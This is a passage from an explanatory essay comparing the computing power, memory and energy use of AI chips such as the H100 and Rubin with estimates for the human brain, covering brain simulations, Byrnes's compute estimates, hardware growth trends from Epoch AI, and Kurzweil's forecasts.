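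NVIDIA's newest chip in late 2026 is Rubin. Volume shipments began in August and the chip is still scarce, according to Peterson's *Nvidia Rubin Architecture* (2026), a post on a cloud vendor's blog. NVIDIA advertises 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers from a data center with 40,000 Rubin chips, or 4,000 TFLOPS per chip. Each chip has 288 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 22 TB per second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years*. Early guidance in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* put the chip's power at roughly 1,800 watts.

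Rubin is therefore about four times as fast as the H100 at the same precision. Nvidia also advertises 50,000 TFLOPS for Rubin at 4 bits. Comparing that figure with the H100's 989 TFLOPS, which is measured at a higher precision, would misleadingly suggest that Rubin is fifty times as fast.

### Storing and reading 10¹⁴ synapses

Suppose the simplest kind of model from Carlsmith's estimate has 10¹⁴ synapses that each receive one spike a second. If each spike takes one operation, the model needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. One H100 could run it at a tenth of the chip's peak speed.

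But the program also has to store the strength of every synapse. At one byte each, 10¹⁴ synapses take up 100 TB, the memory of 1,250 H100s. And each time a spike reaches a synapse, the program has to fetch that synapse's strength. With 10¹⁴ arrivals a second, that means reading 100 TB a second, which takes the full memory bandwidth of about 30 H100s.

| | The model needs | H100s required | Rubin chips required |
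|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Memory bandwidth | 100 TB a second | 30 | 5 |
| Memory capacity | 100 TB | 1,250 | about 350 |

A more complicated synapse does not change this pattern much. At 10 operations per spike, the model would need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is all the arithmetic one H100 can do, but it would still need the memory of 1,250 H100s. A cluster of that size has a peak of 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and the simple model would use less than one ten-thousandth of that.

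The bandwidth requirement depends on how often neurons fire. At 0.1 spikes a second, the low end of Carlsmith's range, three H100s would be enough, but no chip reads memory with perfect efficiency. GPUs (graphics processing units) such as the H100 read memory in blocks of many bytes, so a program that needs only one byte from each block wastes the rest. Storing all of a neuron's outgoing synapses together avoids some of this waste, because one spike travels to all of them. But the program also has to update each receiving neuron, and those are still scattered across memory.

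The amount of memory needed doesn't depend on how often neurons fire, because the program has to store a synapse's strength even if the synapse is silent all day. Some estimates put the information in that strength at about one bit, which would reduce the total to 12.5 TB, or 157 H100s. But the program also has to store where each synapse leads. It takes 37 bits to identify one of 86 billion neurons, so an arbitrary wiring diagram adds nearly five bytes per synapse. Most connections in the brain are local, so a clever code could shorten these addresses, but one byte per synapse is still not an especially high estimate.

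### What simulations have achieved

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) find the same imbalance in somewhat more detailed models. They estimate that simulating one mouse neuron and its synapses takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so its whole brain would take around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 1 to 2 TB. One H100 can do about ten times that much arithmetic, but it would take 13 to 25 H100s to provide the memory.

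With that much memory per neuron, one H100 could hold between 2.7 and 5.3 million neurons. That is more than enough for a fruit fly's 140,000 or so, but less than a tenth of a mouse brain and less than a ten-thousandth of a human one. Simulating a human brain's 86 billion neurons this way would fill the memory of 16,000 to 32,000 H100s. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* gives similar numbers for the simplest possible neuron models: about 20 GPUs for a mouse and 20,000 for a person. Schons adds that the larger machine would still run slowly, because its chips would spend most of their time moving data.

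Part of the delay arises because most of these programs recalculate every neuron and synapse about 10,000 times a second, whether or not anything has happened, and each pass reads the whole model from memory. When a brain is too large for one chip, the chips also have to send one another every spike that crosses between them. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore name memory capacity and the links between chips, rather than processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for brains the size of a mammal's. Chip makers have improved both more slowly than processing power. Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives would cut the computation by a factor of a hundred or more, but it would not reduce the memory needed, and few GPU programs support it.

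The simulation closest to human scale is a model of all 86 billion neurons, which researchers at Fudan University in China published in 2024. They ran it on 14,012 older GPUs with 16 GB of memory each, or about 224 TB in total. The model had 47.8 trillion synapses, so there were less than five bytes of memory per synapse. It used simple integrate-and-fire neurons and ran between 65 and 119 times slower than a real brain, depending on how often the neurons fired. According to Schons, the simulation covered about five minutes of brain time. At the slowest speed, that takes roughly ten hours.

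This speed is a poor guide to what the hardware could do with a more realistic model, because some of the simplifications made the model easier to run and others made it harder. The researchers gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, which Schons puts at a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Adding the missing synapses would take several times as much memory. But they ran the model at 7 to 30 spikes per neuron per second, well above the rates of 0.1 to 1 that Carlsmith considers likely, and slower firing would reduce the traffic between chips.

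An earlier simulation on K, a Japanese supercomputer, covered only the cerebellum. It had 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses, used 82,944 processors and ran 578 times slower than real time. Its designers tested it on a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene, and one type of simulated cell fired 50 to 80 times a second, within the range biologists have measured in animals.

The Fudan researchers compared their model with brain scans of a person looking at pictures and rating the emotions they aroused. The correlation between simulated and measured activity was 0.75 across the cortex. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers had adjusted the model's parameters to fit scans from the same task. The scans also record changes in blood flow averaged over many neurons, so a model can match them without reproducing the activity of any single neuron.

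### Missing data about the brain

The Fudan model leaves out most of what distinguishes one person's brain from another's. Nobody has a map of the connections in a human brain, so the researchers inferred them from scans that divide the brain into cubes three millimeters wide. The scans suggest how strongly two cubes are connected, but not which neuron in one connects to which neuron in the other. The program chose those connections at random, within the limits set by the scans.

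Zanichelli and colleagues note that most brain models also ignore the slow chemical signals that change how whole groups of neurons behave. Their own resource estimates exclude glia and the lasting changes in synapses that underlie learning, so a brain built to those specifications could not form new memories.

The worm *C. elegans* shows that better hardware would not supply the missing facts. Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple neurons, several times as many as the worm has. But the worm's wiring diagram shows only which neurons connect, not how strongly or with what effect. To learn that, researchers need to watch the neurons in action, and the best recordings so far cover about half of them, in worms that could not move. When the worm crawls freely, its head swings too quickly for the microscopes to follow, and the recordings cover less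 than a third of its neurons.

The fruit fly is the most encouraging case. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model from the complete wiring diagram of a fly's brain. When they fed simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons, the resulting activity resembled recordings from real flies, and the model reproduced parts of feeding and grooming. Most of the simulated brain stayed inactive during these tests, and the model could not learn, fly or court a mate.

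There is much less data for people. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to single synapses is about one cubic millimeter, or roughly a millionth of the whole. Software has identified some 16,000 cells in it, but the original release included only 104 that people had checked and corrected. Surgeons can record from individual neurons with fine probes during operations, but a single probe picks up about a hundred at a time, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a human brain will probably never be possible. They hope to learn from small animals how to predict a neuron's behavior from its structure. There is some evidence that this can work, since the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength in one region of the mouse cortex. Until researchers can do this for a whole brain, a faster computer would speed up simulations, but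 they would still rely on the same guesses.

### Whether a machine needs to copy neurons

All these requirements apply to a program that copies the brain's parts. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which behaves like a brain because the same things happen inside it, from a simulation, which matches only the behavior. The claim that one chip equals one brain requires only a simulation.

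In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes argues that such a program would need much less computing power than a copy. He calls 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound for an AI that does science at the level of John von Neumann. He starts from Carlsmith's calculation, but thinks 10¹⁴ synapses is a better estimate than 10¹⁵, and 0.1 spikes a second is better than 1, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second. He allows one operation for each, partly because in one model of cortical neurons the branches do little more than simple logic, such as checking whether several inputs arrive together. He would then divide the total by perhaps 100, because engineers who understood the brain's methods could program them directly, though he admits he has no justification for that particular number.

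He illustrates the saving in computing power with the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, people played its games on 25-megahertz home computers, using programs that imitated the console imperfectly but well enough. A programmer who later tried to imitate it exactly struggled to reach full speed on a 3-gigahertz machine, a thousand times as fast as the original. But the people who wrote the imperfect imitations knew what the console's instructions were supposed to do, and nobody knows the equivalent for the brain.

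Byrnes thinks memory is no obstacle either. He guesses that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge a language model has, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip, and that this would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits. The whole cortex would then hold around 10 GB, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. To accumulate that much, a person would have to store 100 bits every second for 25 years, a rate he considers, if anything, too high. His example, a gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090, could read all 10 GB a hundred times a second. He later considered 100 GB instead and found that his conclusions changed little, although 100 GB would not fit in the memory of one H100.

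He points to vision to explain why the brain would use so many synapses for so little information. The visual cortex has a separate patch of tissue for each small part of the scene, and each patch has to learn separately to detect edges. An image-recognition program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere.

Several people who commented on the post disagreed. One accepted the figure of 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses but argued that a GPU could not handle them efficiently. GPUs reach their peak speed on dense arithmetic, which uses every entry in a table. A table of the brain's connections would be mostly empty, and only a few neurons fire at any moment. To use the GPU's fastest mode, a program would have to fill the gaps with zeros and multiply those too. The commenter estimated that this would require processing at least ten times as many entries 100 times a second, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s,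 the peak rate of about 100 H100s. The H100's sparsity feature would help little, since it skips only half the entries and requires a fixed pattern. If the program fetched only the synapses it needed, bandwidth would limit it instead, and the commenter estimated that it would need 100 RTX 4090s.

The same commenter rejected the argument from compression, because compact programs are often slow. For example, a neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in very little space but has to run in full to produce a single point, while a large index takes more space but finds the point almost immediately. The brain might likewise use extra synapses to save computation. Byrnes replied that in that case the brain should get more thinking out of each operation than a compact model does, and he compared it with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. By his estimate, one pass forward and back through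 GPT-3 takes about a tenth of the operations that the brain's language areas use in 0.3 seconds. By the commenter's figures, the two were roughly equal. Neither could show that a pass through GPT-3 and 0.3 seconds of human thought accomplish the same amount.

A computer engineer who works on AI chips objected that one chip has too little memory. The engineer estimated that 17 H100s running at their highest advertised rate could do a brain's arithmetic, but that storing its synapses would take 68 TB, the combined memory of 850 H100s. Byrnes answered that programs for language, speech, vision and movement already work with 100 to 100,000 times less memory. The engineer conceded that an AI would probably not need the full 68 TB, but still thought one gaming card had far too little memory, since GPT-3 alone takes up 350 GB at 16 bits per parameter.

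Other disagreements are about the brain itself. The researcher known as Davidad put the brain's computation at about 1,000 operations per synapse per second, which would also bring the total to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Most of his estimate is for learning, which involves slow and complicated changes inside the cell, and he said it would be much lower for a brain that only used what it already knew. When Byrnes wrote the post in 2023, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that human-level AI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after its invention, about 3,000 times Byrnes's upper bound.

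Byrnes has good reason to deny that 100 TB is a minimum. That figure comes from storing every synapse, and existing programs show that some of the brain's abilities do not require this. His critics are right that a GPU's peak rate is a poor guide to how fast it could run a network as sparse as the brain. His estimate depends on an efficient program that nobody had written when he made it. He acknowledged this uncertainty, and lowered his odds slightly after Jacob Cannell, another writer on the subject, argued that training such a system would take about 1,000 GPUs because of the memory required.

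### Energy and brain-like chips

At full power an H100 draws 35 times as much as the brain's 20 watts, but their relative efficiency also depends on how much work the brain does. The H100 performs up to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, and at that rate 20 watts would support 2.8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. The chip is more efficient if the brain's work takes less computation than that, which Carlsmith's range allows, but the brain is 35 times as efficient as the chip if its work takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

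A synapse-by-synapse copy would use far more power. The 1,250 H100s it needs for memory could draw 875 kilowatts, about as much as 44,000 brains. But electricity is cheap enough that even large differences in power use may not matter to a buyer. Byrnes calculates that a machine using 1,000 times as much power as a brain would cost about $2 an hour to run, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At the same price, the 1,250 chips would cost about $88 an hour, not counting cooling or the rest of the computer.

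A chip spends much of its energy moving data between memory and processor, whereas a synapse in the brain both stores a connection's strength and applies it. "Neuromorphic" chips imitate the brain by keeping memory close to the circuits that compute and by working mainly when a spike arrives. IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 had a million artificial neurons and 256 million synapses. Hala Point, a multi-chip system that Intel supplied to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 such systems would match the number of neurons in a human brain, and nearly 800 would reach 10¹⁴ synapses. Missing data would be as much of a problem for them as for any other computer.

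A more recent chip has attracted bolder claims. A team from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences described it in *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors*, published in *Science* in July 2026. A memristor is a component whose electrical resistance can store a number, so the chip can calculate where it stores its data. A press release from the university, republished by Neuroscience News as *New Chip Matches Real-Time Human Brain Speed*, called it the first chip that can match the functioning speed of the human brain. Chik (2026) reported in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* that it was 50 to 478 times faster than an A100, the predecessor of the H100.

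The team measured that speed-up on a problem in medical imaging. According to Peking University, the chip reconstructed the surfaces of the brain's gray and white matter as three-dimensional meshes, which could help surgeons navigate during an operation. It builds each surface in a series of small steps that take 2.12 milliseconds each, finishing in less than half a second. The comparison with the A100 rests partly on simulations of the hardware. The experiment did not test whether the chip can do any of the work that a brain does.

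## How fast chips and total computing grow

Several quantities in computing grow exponentially, but at very different rates, and only some of them describe a single chip. These differences matter because people who make the popular claim expect exponential growth to close any remaining gap between a chip and a brain. Most of the estimates below come from the research institute Epoch AI.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
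|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth of one chip, 2010–2023 | 1.19 times | about 4 years |
| Peak speed of one chip at 16 bits | 1.36 times | 2.3 years |
| Peak speed per dollar | 1.35 to 1.49 times | 2.3 to 1.7 years |
| Total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3 times | about 8 months |
| Computation used to train the largest language models | 5 times | about 5 months |

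### A single chip

The growth rate most relevant to the claim is that of a single chip's peak speed. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, estimated it at 36 percent a year for 16-bit arithmetic. The data come from Epoch AI's database of AI chips, which relies mainly on manufacturers' data sheets, so they describe peak, not sustained, performance.

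Rahman compares chips at the same precision because chips have also become faster by using shorter numbers. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) estimates that chips run about 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers in specialized circuits as with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. That gain equals about seven years of growth at the usual rate, but designers can make the switch only once. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a higher growth rate of 1.6 times a year since 2015 for "raw machine learning performance," which probably includes some of this gain. AI developers now commonly use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, so designers have little room left to shorten them.

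Performance per dollar has grown about as fast as performance per chip, or somewhat faster. Epoch AI estimates growth of 35 percent a year, with a range of 25 to 47 percent, based on its database of individual chips. Its more recent estimate is 49 percent, with a range of 36 to 66 percent, but covers only 2023 to 2025. For that estimate, Epoch AI divided the total performance of the chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, so popular chips count for more. Epoch AI also found that performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100. The two ranges overlap, and one change of generation is weak evidence that the long-term trend has sped up.

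Memory used to grow more slowly. Among 47 AI chips released between 2010 and 2023, capacity doubled every 4 years and bandwidth every 4.1 years. Growth has been faster in the newest chips. Between the H100 of 2022 and Nvidia's Rubin of 2026, capacity grew 3.6 times and bandwidth 6.6 times, while 16-bit arithmetic grew 4 times. The combined memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 has also grown faster than their combined computing power, at 4.1 times a year compared with 3.3, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 to 63 percent of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025.

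### All chips together

Total computing power grows much faster than the power of one chip because people keep buying more chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. If the average chip improves by 36 percent a year, the number sold must rise by about 84 percent a year to account for the rest. Growth was faster in 2023, at a factor of roughly 6, after ChatGPT set off a surge in demand. There are some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant and suggests that buyers may be between generations of chips.

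Epoch AI estimates these sales from financial reports and company disclosures. It converts different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak performance. By this measure, companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, though not all of the chips were running yet.

Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train one model. For the largest language models, it has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, and Epoch AI gives a range of 4 to 6. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One H100 running constantly at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need nearly 16,000 years to do that much arithmetic. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the largest machines for such training have more than 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city.

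### Better algorithms

Developers also find ways to get the same performance from less computation. Epoch AI estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At the central estimate, that is an improvement of about 2.8 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reached a similar figure from the falling price of running models. It considered only open models, to exclude price cuts due to competition, and divided out the falling price of hardware. The remaining improvement was about 3 times a year.

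*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares these two estimates with a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic, and notes that the three agree closely.

Other methods give very different results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. This analysis looks at the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute so far, and finds that the compute required falls by a factor of about 60 a year. The estimate is an average over several levels of ability, with weights the author chose subjectively. It also measures the compute needed to match an existing ability, which may be easier than creating a new one. Even Epoch AI's more conservative work gives a wide range, from 2 to 6 times a year.

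### How the rates combine

Researchers often combine hardware and software in one number called effective compute. Epoch AI defines it as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

Faster chips supply about a fifth of the growth in training compute, measured in doublings, which can be added together. The fivefold increase in compute is 2.32 doublings, and the 1.36-fold increase in chip speed is 0.44. Longer training runs supply a similar share, since developers have made them about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. The remaining factor of about 2.6 comes mostly from using more chips.

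| Source of growth | Multiplier per year | Doublings per year | Share of training compute growth | Share of effective compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.36 | 0.44 | 19% | 11% |
| Longer runs | 1.4 | 0.49 | 21% | 12% |
| More chips | 2.6 | 1.39 | 60% | 36% |
| Better algorithms | 3 | 1.58 | – | 41% |

When algorithms are included, the chip's share falls to about a ninth. This share varies much less than the estimates of algorithmic progress do. It is 13 percent if algorithmic efficiency doubles each year, 9 percent if efficiency grows sixfold, and about 5 percent at MIRI's rate of 60 times.

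Epoch AI has also measured the hardware factors directly in the largest models since 2018. Each year, chip speed grew by a factor of 1.41, the number of chips by 1.69 and the length of training by 1.53. Faster chips accounted for about a quarter of the growth in training compute in that period. The product of the three factors, 3.6, is lower than the measured growth in training compute of about 4.2 times a year because Epoch AI had data on all three for only some models.

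In ten years, a chip that improves by 36 percent a year becomes about 22 times as fast, while a quantity that grows fivefold each year becomes nearly 10 million times as large. Predicting a single chip's speed from the growth of AI training will therefore give a figure that is far too high. Better algorithms could let a chip match a person at a lower speed, but they don't help it reach a fixed number of FLOP/s.

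### When one chip reaches each brain estimate

Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2022, as the H100 roughly does, and chips improve by 36 percent a year. The time until one chip reaches a given brain estimate is

years = log(brain estimate ÷ 10¹⁵) ÷ log(1.36)

The table also gives the dates for the faster rate of 1.6 times a year.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Years after 2022 | Date at 1.36 times a year | Date at 1.6 times a year |
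|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 0 | already reached | already reached |
| 10¹⁶ | 7.5 | about 2030 | about 2027 |
| 10¹⁷ | 15 | about 2037 | about 2032 |
| 10²¹ | 45 | about 2067 | about 2051 |

At the slower growth rate of 36 percent a year, four years would have produced a chip of 3.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Rubin's advertised peak is slightly higher, at 4 × 10¹⁵. But if the early guidance on its power use is right, arithmetic per watt rose by less than 60 percent in those four years, and much of the gain in speed came from using more electricity.

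The forecast date for 10²¹ FLOP/s deserves little confidence because Epoch AI's record of steady growth covers about two decades, and the forecast projects that growth over a period more than twice as long. A data center, however, can already reach 10²¹. The largest known, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the peak performance of about 1.5 million H100s, or roughly 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

These dates concern only arithmetic. A program that copies the brain synapse by synapse would also need the memory of 1,250 H100s. If memory per chip doubles every four years, one chip will have that much around 2063, or around 2044 at the faster pace seen between the H100 and Rubin. A chip could therefore reach Carlsmith's upper estimate of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s years before it could hold such a copy.

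### How the old forecasts have fared

Moravec and Kurzweil forecast when a brain's worth of computing would be cheap, so their dates depend on performance per dollar. In 1998, Moravec predicted that about $1,000 would buy 10¹⁴ instructions per second in the 2020s. By the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, a unit in which one 16-bit operation counts as 16. At that price, 10¹⁴ 16-bit FLOP/s cost about $1,100. Moravec's forecast was therefore close, although this price excludes the rest of the computer and an instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP.

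Kurzweil's forecast was too optimistic. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that 10¹⁶ calculations per second would cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037. He expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of 10 billion brains by about 2049. At Epoch AI's prices for the end of 2025, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s cost about $114,000 at 16 bits, or $29,000 at 4 bits. Consumer graphics cards can offer more arithmetic for the money than data-center chips, but even at a tenth of the price per operation, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at 16 bits would cost about 11 times his $1,000 target.

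If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49 percent a year, the 16-bit price will fall to $1,000 around the end of 2037. At 35 percent a year, it will take until about 2041. A single chip that performs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s may arrive around 2030, close to 2029, the year Kurzweil gave for human-level machines. It will probably cost far more than $1,000.

Kurzweil's error came from the growth rate. He fitted a curve to the computing speed that $1,000 had bought during the twentieth century:

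speed per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

In the formula, the year appears in an exponent inside another exponent, so the growth rate keeps rising. By 2023, the formula puts annual growth in performance per dollar at a factor of 2.1, well above either of Epoch AI's estimates. For the end of 2025, it gives about 10¹⁷ calculations per second for $1,000, more than a thousand times what buyers of AI chips actually got at 16-bit precision.

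Other forecasters made a milder version of this mistake. An essay from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, describes a 2007 prediction that cheap computers would reach 10¹⁶ operations a second in the late 2020s. The prediction was based on steady growth by a factor of about 300 every decade, whereas Epoch AI's rates amount to a factor of 20 to 54 per decade.

### The law of accelerating returns

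Kurzweil calls his rule of rising growth rates the law of accelerating returns, and he derives it from a few equations. *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and *V* is the speed of computation that a fixed amount of money buys. He assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, and that people add to knowledge at a rate proportional to speed:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants, and dW/dt is the rate at which knowledge grows. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

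dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

This is ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. To get a rising growth rate, Kurzweil adds the resources that people devote to computing, *N*, and assumes that these grow exponentially as well:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) × W

Knowledge now grows each year by a percentage that is itself growing exponentially. The solution is a double exponential:

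W = W₀ exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × e^(c₄t))

Since *V* is proportional to *W*, speed follows the same curve. Suppose resources double every ten years and speed at first doubles every three years. After ten years, speed doubles every eighteen months, and after twenty years, every nine months.

The result depends on the assumption that V = c₁W, which means that twice as much knowledge always makes computers twice as fast. Kurzweil thinks this is conservative, because independent inventions multiply each other's effects. A better circuit and a better algorithm that each double a computer's speed will together make it four times as fast. But it could also become harder to get more speed out of each addition to knowledge. Suppose that speed grows only with the square root of knowledge, so that people must learn four times as much to double it. The last equation then becomes

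dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) × √W

In its solution, √W, and therefore *V*, eventually grows in proportion to e^(c₄t). This is ordinary exponential growth, with computers improving only as fast as resources grow. Any other power of *W* below 1 also gives exponential growth, though at a different rate. With a power above 1, the equations give infinite knowledge at a finite date. Kurzweil considers such equations too but finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine, given finite matter and energy.

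He also derives a double exponential another way, by adding a term proportional to *W* log *W* to represent the benefits of a growing network. He chose that term largely because it appears to fit past trends, so it provides little independent support.

The assumption is hard to test directly because nobody can measure *W* separately from the computers it is supposed to explain. But Kurzweil's law also requires the doubling time to keep shrinking, which can be tested. He wrote that computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2005. Epoch AI's estimates for AI chips imply that performance per dollar now doubles every 1.7 to 2.3 years. Growth is still exponential, but it is slower than the rate Kurzweil reported twenty years ago.

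### Whether the growth can continue

*Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* also accuses Kurzweil of choosing examples that suit him. Commenters on the review listed technologies that had improved slowly or stalled, including nuclear power, drug discovery and skyscraper construction. One pointed out that the speed record for a crewed aircraft dated from 1976. Another objected that Kurzweil based his solar power forecasts on the total amount installed, which had grown quickly, instead of the energy a dollar buys, which had grown slowly. People make the same mistake with computing when they use the growth in all chips sold to predict what one chip will do.

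A more general objection is that exponential growth eventually runs into a limit, producing an S-curve that rises exponentially at first and then levels off. Early on, an S-curve looks almost the same as an exponential curve, so a good fit to past data cannot rule out a slowdown. A commenter defending Kurzweil replied that Kurzweil never claimed exponential growth would last forever, only that it often outlasts the technology that started it.

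The history of chips supports that reply so far. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, has stalled, which Kurzweil did not foresee. Epoch AI found no significant change in the clock speed of AI chips between 2010 and 2023. Single pieces of silicon have also reached the largest area that manufacturing equipment can print, about 858 square millimeters. The number of transistors per chip doubled every 2.9 years, more slowly than performance. Designers made up the difference with more parallel circuits and with circuits specialized for neural networks. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, adjusted for inflation, but has roughly 200 times the performance.

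Past success doesn't guarantee another replacement, and designers have already used up most of the gain from shorter numbers. Power is another constraint. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020. Efficiency has improved at about the same rate as performance per dollar, so the electricity needed to run a dollar's worth of chips has stayed roughly the same, and total consumption rises with spending. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI data centers had a capacity of tens of gigawatts in late 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. A new one-gigawatt data center takes about two years to build.

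The supply of parts is also tight. Three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. AI chips used more than 90 percent of that memory in 2025, and its price jumped in early 2026. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. These shortages limit the number of chips more directly than the speed of each chip, so they could slow the growth of total computing first.

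Money may run short even sooner. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of training the largest models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Epoch AI now puts the factor at 3.5. Developers have also relied on longer training runs, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because hardware and algorithms improve so much in the meantime. At the present rate, runs will reach that length around 2027.

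Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains how the leading companies have increased their computing power faster than the rest of the industry. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4 times a year through 2025, while the world's total grew about 3 times. OpenAI and Anthropic had room to grow this way because together they used only about 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they start with a fifth and keep growing at those rates, they will use about 80 percent within five years, and after that they can grow only as fast as the total.

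Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output. For total computing power to grow fourfold each year, buyers would have to multiply their spending by about 2.7 annually, even if performance per dollar rises 49 percent a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $50 trillion in 2031, around half of current world output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. The same problem applies to Kurzweil's equations, because their growth rate keeps rising only while the resources *N* keep growing exponentially. If spending leveled off, companies could still add to their stock of chips for years, and chips could keep improving.

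## Comparing chips and people by the work they turn out

One way to compare a chip with a person is to measure how much analytical work each does in a given time, such as words written or programs finished. This does not require an estimate of the brain's computing power, because anyone can time a person and a chip at the same job. But the result depends heavily on the unit of output, and the units that are easiest to count can be poor guides to the value of the work.

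### Words per second

Take a language model with 30 billion parameters that uses one byte for each. It takes up 30 GB, so it fits in the memory of one H100. To produce a token, the chip does about one multiplication and one addition for every parameter, or 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP in all. If it sustains 30 percent of its 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, its output is

tokens per second = (0.3 × 10¹⁵) ÷ (6 × 10¹⁰) = 5,000

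The chip can reach this rate only by generating text for many users at once. It has to read all 30 GB from memory to produce one user's next token, and its memory bandwidth limits it to about 110 such reads a second, so one user gets at most about 110 tokens a second. But once the chip has fetched a parameter, it can use it for other users' texts too, and serving 45 users at 110 tokens a second produces about 5,000 in total.

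Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, give 160 words a minute as a comfortable speed for a spoken presentation. That is about 3.6 tokens a second. By this measure, the chip produces as much text as about 1,400 people talking at once, and a single stream of its output matches about 30 people.

The same chip equals one brain if both are rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Comparing them by output gives a different result because the model uses far less computation per word. A brain working at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations for each token spoken, more than 4,600 times as many as the model, but it would also be seeing, keeping the body upright and deciding what to say next. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that a computer with the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could run the leading language models of the time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second.

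Several assumptions in the example favor the chip. The chip needs a constant supply of users, and long conversations slow it down because it has to store and reread a record of each one. The model is also small. One ten times as large would need at least four H100s to hold it and would write about 500 tokens a second per chip, equal to about 140 speakers. Most importantly, the calculation counts every token as equally valuable, including mistakes and the notes that some models write before they answer.

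Other assumptions understate the chip's output. Using 8-bit arithmetic would roughly double its peak speed, and many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. A chip can also write all day and night. Changing the assumptions could move the result by a factor of ten either way, but the chip would still produce far more words than any person.

### Clock speed and long chains of reasoning

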